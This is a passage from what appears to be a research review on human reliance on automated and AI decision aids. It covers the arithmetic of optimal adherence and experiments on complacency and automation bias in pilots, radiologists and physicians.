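Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can erode people's efforts to correct it. Their counts are better explained by clinicians' general reluctance to change their answers. In those four datasets, clinicians kept correct first answers against wrong advice 85 to 91 percent of the time, and wrong first answers against correct advice 59 to 84 percent of the time. They resisted bad advice well, but mainly because they resisted most advice. In all four datasets they would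 have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI output, which puts them on the low-adherence side of any peak.

### Following the AI when unsure

People don't usually choose at random which outputs to override. Almog models a worker who estimates the probability that their first answer is right. If the AI gives a different answer, the worker switches to it when that probability is below a cutoff. Almog proves that accuracy is highest when the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy, so with an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, workers should switch whenever they are less than 85 percent sure.

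In cases where a worker is 60 percent sure, keeping every first answer would make the worker right 60 percent of the time, and using the AI's answers would raise that to 85 percent. The whole 25-point gain comes from switching when the worker and the AI disagree, since the choice makes no difference when they agree. Switching gains only 1 point when the worker is 84 percent sure, and it loses 10 points when the worker is 95 percent sure. As the cutoff for switching rises, accuracy therefore climbs more and more slowly, peaks when the cutoff is 85 percent, and then falls.

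The table below shows the arithmetic for an invented task with two options. The AI is right 85 percent of the time. The worker's confidence is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, so the worker alone would be right 75 percent of the time.

| Worker switches if less sure than | Switches, share of all cases | Adherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (never switches) | 0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
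| 75% | 20.6% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| 85% | 26.4% | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| 95% | 30.8% | 98.3% | 86.3% |
| 100% (always switches) | 32.5% | 100% | 85.0% |

This is a true inverted U, and the worker is attentive throughout. The worker is most accurate when adherence is about 94 percent, well above the AI's accuracy of 85 percent. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so setting the cutoff 10 points too high or too low reduces accuracy by only 1 point.

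In Almog's model, workers who expect an evaluator to penalise switching use a lower cutoff and give up some accuracy to look less dependent on the AI. This matches how the Upwork freelancers behaved when their switching was visible.

Accuracy peaks below complete deference only if the worker is sometimes more than 85 percent sure of their first answer. A worker who never reaches that level should switch at every disagreement. The model also requires workers' confidence to match their accuracy. Someone who feels 90 percent sure when they are right only 70 percent of the time will keep too many first answers and lose accuracy through overconfidence rather than inattention.

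A more fragile assumption is that the worker's information is independent of the AI's, so that the AI is right 85 percent of the time however sure the worker is. Suppose instead that half the cases are easy and half are hard. The worker is 90 percent sure on the easy cases and 80 percent sure on the hard ones, and is right at those rates. The AI is right on all the easy cases and 70 percent of the hard ones. Overall, the worker and the AI are each right 85 percent of the time.

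A worker who uses the 85 percent cutoff will keep their own answers on the easy cases, take the AI's on the hard ones, and be right only 80 percent of the time. Never switching and always switching both give 85 percent, so a middle level of switching does worse here than either extreme. Taking the AI's answers only on the easy cases would give 90 percent, but the worker could discover this only by learning where the AI makes mistakes.

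Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. They consider a person and an AI who both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that when either gives cases an 80 percent chance of being positive, 80 percent of those cases are. Any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or a no will in some situations be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. This applies both to following whoever is more confident and to averaging the probabilities.

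The theorem shows only that calibration can't guarantee that such rules will work, not that they usually fail. Independence can help, and so can records of how often each party was right when the two disagreed. The one safe exception is to override the AI only when certain that it is wrong. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because the person might be wrong in exactly the cases where the AI disagrees.

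*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap. In its model, people who combined the two correctly would always be more accurate with the AI's help than the AI alone, but people who neglect the overlap become less accurate than the AI alone once it is capable enough. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI becomes more capable than the person.

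### How the peak moves as the AI improves

The straight line represents people who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the ceiling represents people who do so as well as possible. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, covers the range in between. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to spotting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

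Some outputs seem more likely to be right than others. Correct outputs tend to give a stronger impression of being right than wrong ones do, but the two overlap. The theory represents the impressions from correct and wrong outputs as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime). A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. With a d′ of 1, a person comparing a correct output with a wrong one would pick the correct one about 76 percent of the time.

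The person accepts every output whose impression is above some threshold, so a lower threshold means higher adherence. If H is the share of correct outputs the person accepts and F the share of wrong ones, then

adherence = a × H + (1 − a) × F

accuracy = a × H + (1 − a) × (1 − F)

Accuracy is highest if the threshold falls where an output is as likely to be wrong as right. Overriding beyond that point spoils more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones. Measured from the centre of the curve for wrong outputs, the best threshold is

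d′/2 + ln((1 − a)/a)/d′

The following figures illustrate these formulas and do not come from an experiment. With a d′ of 1 and an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, the best threshold is −0.35. The person then accepts 91 percent of the correct outputs and 64 percent of the wrong ones. Adherence is about 83 percent and accuracy is about 74.7 percent, 4.7 points above the AI's. If the same person's adherence were 70 percent, matching the AI's accuracy, their accuracy would be about 73.1 percent.

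With the same d′ of 1, the peak moves as follows:

| AI accuracy | Best adherence | Accuracy at the peak | Gain over accepting everything | Wrong outputs accepted at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 70.5% | 10.5 points | 46% |
| 70% | 83% | 74.7% | 4.7 points | 64% |
| 80% | 94% | 81.4% | 1.4 points | 81% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 90.1% | 0.1 points | 96% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 95.0% | 0.01 points | 99% |

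With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, this person does best by overriding about 6 outputs in 10,000, which gains one extra right answer in roughly 11,000 decisions. A peak exists mathematically, but no realistic experiment could detect it, and in practice the best policy is to accept everything.

A person with a d′ of 1 would lose accuracy by matching their adherence to the AI's accuracy. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and they override 5 percent of its outputs, they would spoil more than three right answers for every mistake they corrected, and their accuracy would fall to about 92.3 percent. With a d′ of 2 and the same AI, the best adherence is about 97.8 percent, and the gain is almost a full percentage point.

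The arithmetic therefore produces a peak only if people have some ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones and override those that seem most likely to be wrong, but complacency is not required. The last column of the table also shows why a high rate of accepting wrong outputs is weak evidence of complacency. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, a person who pays full attention and makes the best possible use of a d′ of 1 will still accept 99 percent of its mistakes.

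A d′ of 1 may overstate how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When people's own judgements differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice 34 percent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, but this covers only disagreements, whereas the table covers all outputs.

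The people and the AI disagreed in about 34 cases out of 100. The AI was right in 21 of those and the people in 13. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people resolved 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly and would have resolved 21 by switching every time. With a d′ of 0.43, the best they could have done was between 21 and 22, by switching in about 87 percent of disagreements. They switched in about 29 percent. The calculation pools AIs whose accuracy ranged from 52 to 87 percent, so it won't hold for each dataset, but on average people were far below the peak.

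In Berger and colleagues' model, the peak also depends on the person's own accuracy. The person should lean toward accepting the AI's advice if the AI is more accurate than they are, and toward rejecting it if the AI is less accurate. If the two are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so the person should lean neither way. In practice, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in leaning between high and low performers, although low performers had more to gain from accepting advice.

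### What the formulas leave out

In a task with more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee a right one. The workers in Almog's study chose among 16 categories, so someone who correctly rejected "bear" could still wrongly choose "dog". With more than two options, a person should also sometimes follow the AI even though it is probably wrong, such as when its answer has a 40 percent chance of being right and their own has a 30 percent chance.

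Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, while a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose that accepting a wrong output does nine times as much harm as overriding a correct one. With a d′ of 1 and an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, harm is then lowest at about 88 percent adherence, whereas accuracy is highest at about 99.9 percent. The person would be less accurate at 88 percent adherence but would accept fewer wrong outputs.

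The formulas treat the AI's accuracy as a single fixed number, but it can differ between hospitals and kinds of patient, and the best adherence will differ with it. Many systems also give a confidence level with each answer, which can help people decide which outputs to override. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which also uses a signal-detection model, shows that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions if its confidence is a better guide to its mistakes. The formulas above give the same result. Users with a d′ of 2 can reach at most about 89 percent accuracy with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, while users with a d′ of 1 can reach less than 86 percent with an AI that is right 85 percent of the time.

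Finally, these formulas leave out the time and attention a radiologist needs to judge whether the AI has read a scan correctly. If careful checking raises discrimination (d′) from 1 to 2, and the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the radiologist gets about one more right answer per hundred scans. The formulas can't show whether that gain is worth the extra time, or how long a radiologist could keep checking that carefully.

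## What did the experiments on complacency and automation bias find?

In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure how well people monitor machines that are usually right. They put students, pilots and air traffic controllers in front of simulated cockpits and radar screens, made the automation fail occasionally, and counted how many failures people caught. Busy people missed many of them. Many people also followed wrong instructions from the automation even though correct instruments were in plain view. Missing more of a machine's failures did not necessarily make people less accurate overall, and in one of the best-known experiments, people who had the machine's help still got more right in total.

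### Watching a machine while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They ran two experiments with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first experiment, participants kept the aircraft on target by hand, managed its fuel, and watched for system malfunctions. The automation detected and handled most malfunctions, so participants had to step in only when it missed one.

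For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups' detection rates differed widely. People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33 percent of its failures, while people whose automation varied detected 82 percent. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures whether the reliability was constant or varied.

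People could evidently see the failures when they had nothing else to do, so the poor results in the first experiment probably reflect where their attention went. Reliable automation can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the constant groups had automation that missed many malfunctions. A machine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes, well or badly, may stop attracting attention. However, the detection rates alone don't show how often anyone looked at the gauges, and the psychologist Neville Moray later objected that even someone who monitors at a sensible rate will miss some failures.

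Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers. An automated aid warned of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better with it and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

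*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* discusses eye-tracking data that suggest why. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often. This is more direct evidence of reduced checking than the 1993 detection rates, and it comes from professionals doing a version of their own job. But it concerns a single conflict, and the controllers decided how much to look, so someone who was tired or struggling might have both looked less and been more likely to miss it.

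### Following the aid against the instruments

In the monitoring experiments, people made errors because the automation gave no warning. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA, studied what happens when automation gives bad advice. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had airline crews handle an engine emergency in a simulator. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. The electronic checklist pointed crews toward shutting down one engine, although the engine instruments indicated that the other was more badly damaged. Of the crews using it, 75 percent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those using paper. The electronic-checklist crews also discussed less information before acting. The error rate among the paper crews shows that the emergency was confusing even without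 the automation.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens replace most of the old dials. During the flights, the automation gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though they had been reminded of five other signs of a fire. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared.

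Shutting down an engine on weak evidence could be a reasonable policy, even if it is often a mistake. A pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, whereas one who shuts down a healthy engine can usually land on the other. The finding that virtually all the pilots shut down the engine is therefore easy to overinterpret. The false memories are harder to explain this way, since a pilot who had knowingly acted on the warning alone would not need to remember other signs. They suggest that some pilots took the warning as proof that the rest of the evidence was there.

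Mosier and her colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the experiment didn't randomly assign that feeling, so careful pilots may simply have been more likely to report it.

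The clearest comparison comes from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka gives the numbers behind it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

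Over about 67 minutes there were 100 events. The aid missed 6 of them and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid failed to respond (an omission error) to 41 percent of the events it missed, while students without it failed to respond to 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions (commission errors), although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that the instructions were wrong. About 23 percent of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

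The errors are only part of the result, as the students' average scores show:

| Events | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row follows from the other two by subtraction. The aid gained its users about 11 right responses and lost them about 6. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid's users would have done worse overall than the students without it once the aid was silent or wrong on about one event in five.

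If the aided students had handled the 12 events without correct prompts as well as the unaided students did, and the rest as they actually did, they would have got about 95 right. The 6-point difference from their actual score is a fair estimate of how much accuracy they lost by checking too little in this task, where checking was quick and the instruments were always accurate.

On average, students underestimated the aid's reliability but still failed to check it, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain the loss. They thought that it notified them of 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent for both. Students' feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map was a better predictor of errors, with a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. Students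 answered these questions after the task, though, so some may have been trying to explain their own behaviour.

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews, and the crews did no better. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference either. Students whose training covered both kinds of error made fewer commission errors than those who had the usual training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but as many omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training didn't eliminate the bias in Skitka's students, but it did reduce commission errors by about a third, which is worthwhile.

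### Cancers that the software did not mark

Mammograms are often ambiguous, unlike cockpit gauges. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied specialists who read mammograms with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas of an image. Among cancers that the software had left unmarked, readers without the software detected 46 percent and readers with it detected 21 percent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats these results as evidence of automation bias.

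In their later paper, Alberdi et al. warn against too quickly accepting the obvious interpretation that readers stopped searching where the software had found nothing. They argue that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when people decide worse with computer help, but the real cause may be a more complex way of deciding under uncertainty.

An invented example shows what they could mean. Suppose a reader notices a faint shadow, gives it a 10 percent chance of being cancer, and orders more tests whenever the chance is above 5 percent. The software marks 80 percent of cancers and 20 percent of harmless shadows. If it leaves this shadow unmarked, the chance of cancer falls to just under 3 percent, so the reader should not order more tests. This reader has looked carefully and reasoned correctly, but will miss some cancers that a reader without the software would have caught.

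Both accounts predict that readers will miss more unmarked cancers, so the drop from 46 to 21 percent doesn't show which is right. But an inattentive reader would spend less time on the unmarked parts of the image, while a reader who treats the missing mark as evidence would look at them for as long as usual. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because telling the second reader to look harder wouldn't help.

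### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Research on complacency came mostly from studies of people monitoring automation, while research on automation bias came mostly from studies of people using decision aids. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey combined the two in a model of how a person goes from using a reliable system to making an error with it. A radiologist who has just started using an AI system can serve as an example.

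The account starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive with a particular system. This depends partly on the system, including its reliability and consistency, and partly on the person, including their attitude to technology. A radiologist who likes new software and has a system that rarely errs would have a high complacency potential, but this is only a tendency, and she may still check every scan.

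Whether she does depends on the situation. If she has other work to attend to, or is tired or unmotivated, the disposition can turn into an attentional bias. She may look at fewer of the scans herself, as people did in the studies of complacency, or she may look at the scan without properly taking in what contradicts the AI. Parasuraman and Manzey needed this second possibility to explain why some people in the AutoCAMS experiments, which simulated a spacecraft's life-support system, opened all the necessary readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

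Next, she loses situation awareness, meaning that she no longer has an accurate picture of what is going on. She knows that the AI called the scan clear, but she doesn't know whether it actually is. If the AI is right, her decision will be right too, and she will have saved time. Her inattention leads to an error, of omission or commission, only if the AI is wrong.

The outcome then affects her future behaviour through two feedback loops. Each time she pays less attention and nothing bad happens, she comes to think it is safe, and her complacency potential rises. If the AI fails and she finds out, her trust and complacency potential both fall.

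These loops are unlikely to balance when a system is very accurate. An AI that is right 99 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of reading 50 scans without a mistake, so on most days a radiologist who read 50 scans would find that skipping the checks did no harm. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, only about one day in 200 would be free of mistakes. The second loop works only if someone discovers the mistake. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine finds out within minutes, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may not find out for two years, if ever.

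The model fits the finding that people who only had to monitor caught nearly all the failures. According to the review, automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and complacency occurs in both novices and experts and isn't overcome by simple practice. The model accounts for complacency in experts because experience, though it can make them better at reading a scan, also gives the model's first loop more time to operate.

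The model's idea of attentional bias is too broad to test easily. If people who don't look at the evidence and people who look but decide wrongly both count as inattentive, few errors could count against the model. It also contains no numbers, so it can't predict how much a heavier workload will reduce checking or how many failures it takes to undo a month of good experience. It is more useful for choosing what to measure, such as eye movements and workload, than for predicting how accurate anyone will be. Parasuraman and Manzey present it as a heuristic framework for further research.

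### Do the effects recur with current AI?

People still follow wrong advice from a language model, but it is less clear that they do so for the reasons in the 2010 model.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

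Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. For the single most likely diagnosis, the figures were 90.5 and 76.1 percent. Only half the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases must have been larger than the averages suggest. Bad advice therefore lowered accuracy considerably, but if the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians still named the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with a planted error.

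Qazi and colleagues attribute the damage to automation bias, but they arguably showed only the effect of misinformation. A physician who receives a false laboratory result will also make more mistakes, even without giving laboratory results too much weight. To show automation bias, an experiment has to establish that people neglected evidence they would otherwise have used, or that they gave a machine's advice more weight than it deserved. The trial also had no group working without AI. Its control group had good AI advice, so the 90.5 percent may include help from ChatGPT, and the results don't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

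The objection seems right about the cause, but the result still matters, because a hospital whose AI gives wrong advice needs to know that 20 hours of training will not fully protect its doctors. The same group has since run a trial of one possible remedy with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,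 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

These drops are much larger than those in Qazi's trial, and the opening run of correct suggestions resembles the first feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. But the drops are measured from accuracy with correct advice. Inexperienced readers might have rated well under 79.7 percent of cases correctly on their own, in which case part of the drop comes from losing good advice rather than from being misled. The rate of wrong suggestions, 30 percent in the main part of the test, may also be far from the rate radiologists would see in practice.

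Studies that include people working without AI provide firmer evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). The review also reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Limited attention could explain this, but so could a sensible decision that some checks weren't worth the effort.

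Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. People answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the language model advising participants was almost always wrong. Some newer models often answered the same questions correctly, so the results are evidence about how people treat wrong advice, not how often AI gives it.

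In the third experiment, participants without AI were correct 28 percent of the time and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. Those with AI were correct 10 percent of the time and rated their confidence at about 76. They declined to answer 1 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those without AI. The control group answered the same questions without advice, so wrong advice clearly displaced better judgement. Participants with AI still said "I don't know" less often when the advice appeared without their asking for it.

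Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. When they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice 4.93 times in six questions instead of 5.44, and were correct 17 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. This suggests that some of the deference came from a lack of effort, which Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows for. But the participants had no gauges to check, only their memory of a film, and closer attention would not have told them the colour of a uniform they could not remember.

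Expertise may offer some protection, but the strongest-looking evidence for this is very thin. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each reviewed four real cases, two with an AI tool and two without. When the tool was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67 percent of the time and trainees 0 percent, which works out to four of six decisions and none of four. If two of those decisions had gone the other way, the groups would have looked much more alike. Across all cases, the clinicians were right 57 percent of the time with the tool and 67 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

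The researchers did not vary how busy people were in any of these last experiments, except possibly the one with 223 professionals, whose design the review describes only briefly. That comparison was decisive in 1993, when people did the same monitoring job badly alongside two other tasks and well on its own. The newer studies show that wrong AI advice lowers accuracy, sometimes below what people manage alone, but they do not show that scarce attention is the reason. A trial that gave physicians the same flawed advice and either 30 or 75 minutes to work through the cases would come much closer to testing whether it is.

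### What the model predicts about the peak

Parasuraman and Manzey's model is about how much people check an aid's outputs, and it bears on adherence only through checking. As people check less, they accept more outputs unexamined, which does no harm when the outputs are right but a great deal when they are wrong. The model therefore predicts that accuracy will fall at high levels of reliance if the aid makes mistakes and attention is scarce, but not if either condition is missing.

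People who rely too much on an aid are less accurate than they would have been if they had checked it, but they can still be more accurate than they would be without it. Skitka's students lost about 6 right responses by checking too little, yet still got 5 more right than the students without the aid. On a graph of accuracy against reliance, their accuracy would decline on the right-hand side but end higher than on the left. If the aid had been wrong more often, the same habits could have left them less accurate than the students without it.

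A heavier workload should make the decline earlier and steeper, because people will have less attention left for checking, however much they trust the aid. An experiment could test this by varying workload and measuring how much people check.

The model does not explain the left-hand side of an inverted U, where accuracy rises with reliance. For accuracy to rise there, people who rely little on the aid must be losing accuracy by rejecting good advice, and no step in the model causes them to reject it. The closest is the second feedback loop, in which a failure lowers trust. In the model, however, lower trust leads people to pay closer attention to the aid, and a radiologist who looks more carefully at a scan has no reason to reject a correct answer more often. Almog's freelancers lost accuracy because they followed a good AI too seldom when an evaluator could see them switch. They were worried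 about their reputation, and a theory of inattention would not have predicted that they would reject good advice for that reason.

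## How much checking of an automated system is the right amount?

To show that a person checked an automated system too little, researchers must first say how much checking would have been enough. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people monitor machines, raised this objection to research on complacency, and Moray returned to it in 2003. Experimenters had counted the failures people missed and concluded that those people were complacent, but even someone who monitors a system sensibly will miss some.

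Moray and Inagaki proposed comparing how often operators check a system with the best possible rate. They called an operator who checks less often than that complacent, one who checks more often sceptical, and one who gets the rate right "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered. This is the closest that research on complacency comes to an inverted U, since an operator can err by checking too little or too much. However, the curve describes how often people check the machine, not how often they follow its advice. The best rate also need not be moderate, since a system that fails often and dangerously may need almost constant monitoring and a very dependable one hardly any.

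Calling someone complacent also blames them. Moray and Inagaki wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", and Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes this passage when discussing accident investigations. In one case it describes, from May 2015, railway workers near Doncaster, England, walked back safely from a job along a line with trains running. After lunch they did it again and had a near miss, and the whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. The earlier walk may have been just as dangerous, but there was no incident to investigate.

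Aerossurance also describes a 2012 proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to drop the label and ask whether people perceived a risk and, if so, whether they chose to tolerate it. The distinction is useful for automation too, because someone who knows how often a system fails may be right to decide that checking is not worth the time, while someone who stops checking because they underestimate the failure rate is mistaken.

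Later researchers have adopted the idea of a standard but have not always specified one. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance", a definition that does not specify what optimal monitoring would be.

### How often to look at a gauge

Moray and Inagaki took their standard from the sampling theorem, a result in communications engineering. If a signal contains no fluctuations faster than W cycles per second, about 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. For example, if a pressure gauge's fastest swing, up and back down, lasts 20 seconds, an operator needs to look at it about every 10 seconds to avoid missing a swing. Looking more often adds no information. With four such gauges and half a second per look, monitoring would take up a fifth of the operator's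 time.

An operator who follows this rule exactly can still miss a failure, because the rule is based on the gauge's usual fluctuations and doesn't account for brief faults outside them. If a gauge normally calls for a look every 10 seconds and a warning shows for only 4, the operator will miss the warning 60 percent of the time.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem ignores both what an operator gives up by looking and how useful the look is. An operator on a quiet night shift can easily spend a fifth of their time looking at a gauge, but a pilot who is landing may not be able to. And an operator doesn't need to reconstruct every movement of a needle that is far from the red zone.

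A simple invented model shows how costs change the answer. Suppose each look takes c seconds away from other work, faults occur on average once every L seconds, and each second that a fault goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing h seconds of work. An operator who looks every T seconds will notice a fault after T/2 seconds on average, so

loss per second = c/T + hT/(2L)

The first term shrinks as looks become rarer, and the second grows. The loss is smallest when

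T = √(2cL/h)

If a look takes 2 seconds, faults occur once an hour, and each second a fault goes unnoticed loses 4 seconds of work, the operator should look once a minute. Looking and unnoticed faults together then take 4 seconds of work per minute, compared with 5 if the operator looks every 30 seconds or every 2 minutes. Performance plotted against how often the operator looks is therefore an inverted U, but a shallow one, since doubling or halving the best rate loses only one more second per minute. If faults occur a hundred times less often, the best interval rises to 10 minutes. An operator who learned that the system was this dependable and cut back from one look a minute to one every ten minutes would be monitoring it correctly.

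In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built a model of this general kind for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and its best monitoring strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This conflicts with the conclusion above that a reliable system should be checked less often because each check is less likely to find anything. The disagreement matters because people do watch reliable automation less. That is an error if reliability should make no difference to monitoring. Otherwise, some reduction is sensible, and the experimenter has to show that people reduced their monitoring too much.

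Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data that others had reported. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored at a higher cost, as a theory of complacency would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers consider inconsistent with a complacency explanation. If good experience with a machine makes people careless, their monitoring should get worse.

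Researchers outside the study of automation have long treated divided attention as a trade-off. Drivers look away from the road for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic, according to an older model that Jokinen et al. (2021) cite in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*. On their account, drivers decide when to switch tasks by considering the probable consequences, not by following a fixed rule. Glancing at the dashboard on an empty road is not complacent, though it might be a mistake in heavy traffic.

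### Comparing people with a complete check

To answer Moray, Parasuraman and Manzey rely on experiments that did set a standard for checking. Manzey's group in Berlin ran them on AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The operator could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, which each stayed visible for 10 seconds. Operators also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

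The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare the readings participants opened with a complete check. For most faults, two to four readings were enough. They warned participants that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that participants opened 60 percent of the relevant readings on average, and that 74 percent of participants accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent among those who missed it. In two later experiments, people checked far more thoroughly, but some still made the same error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human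 Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three versions of the aid with unaided work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people had used the aid and whether it had failed them before.

| Experiment | Readings opened | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 60% of relevant readings | 74% of 23 people | 20% |
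| Manzey and colleagues | 93.5% of necessary readings | 18 of 42 people | 11 of 18 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 92% or 97.4% of necessary readings | 11 of 88 people | 5 of 11 |

The two percentages for Reichenbach and colleagues come from the groups that used the aid longest, the first from people who had not experienced an early failure of the aid and the second from people who had. Manzey and colleagues summarise another AutoCAMS study, in which 21 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

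By this standard, people did under-check, so the experiments meet Moray's demand for a benchmark. But the size of the shortfall depends on the benchmark. Manzey and colleagues separated strictly necessary readings from merely useful ones. Over the session, their participants opened fewer of the useful readings but still opened nearly all the necessary ones. A researcher who counted every useful reading would have recorded growing complacency. Manzey and colleagues call this change an optimisation, and in Moray's terms these people were moving from scepticism toward the eutactic level.

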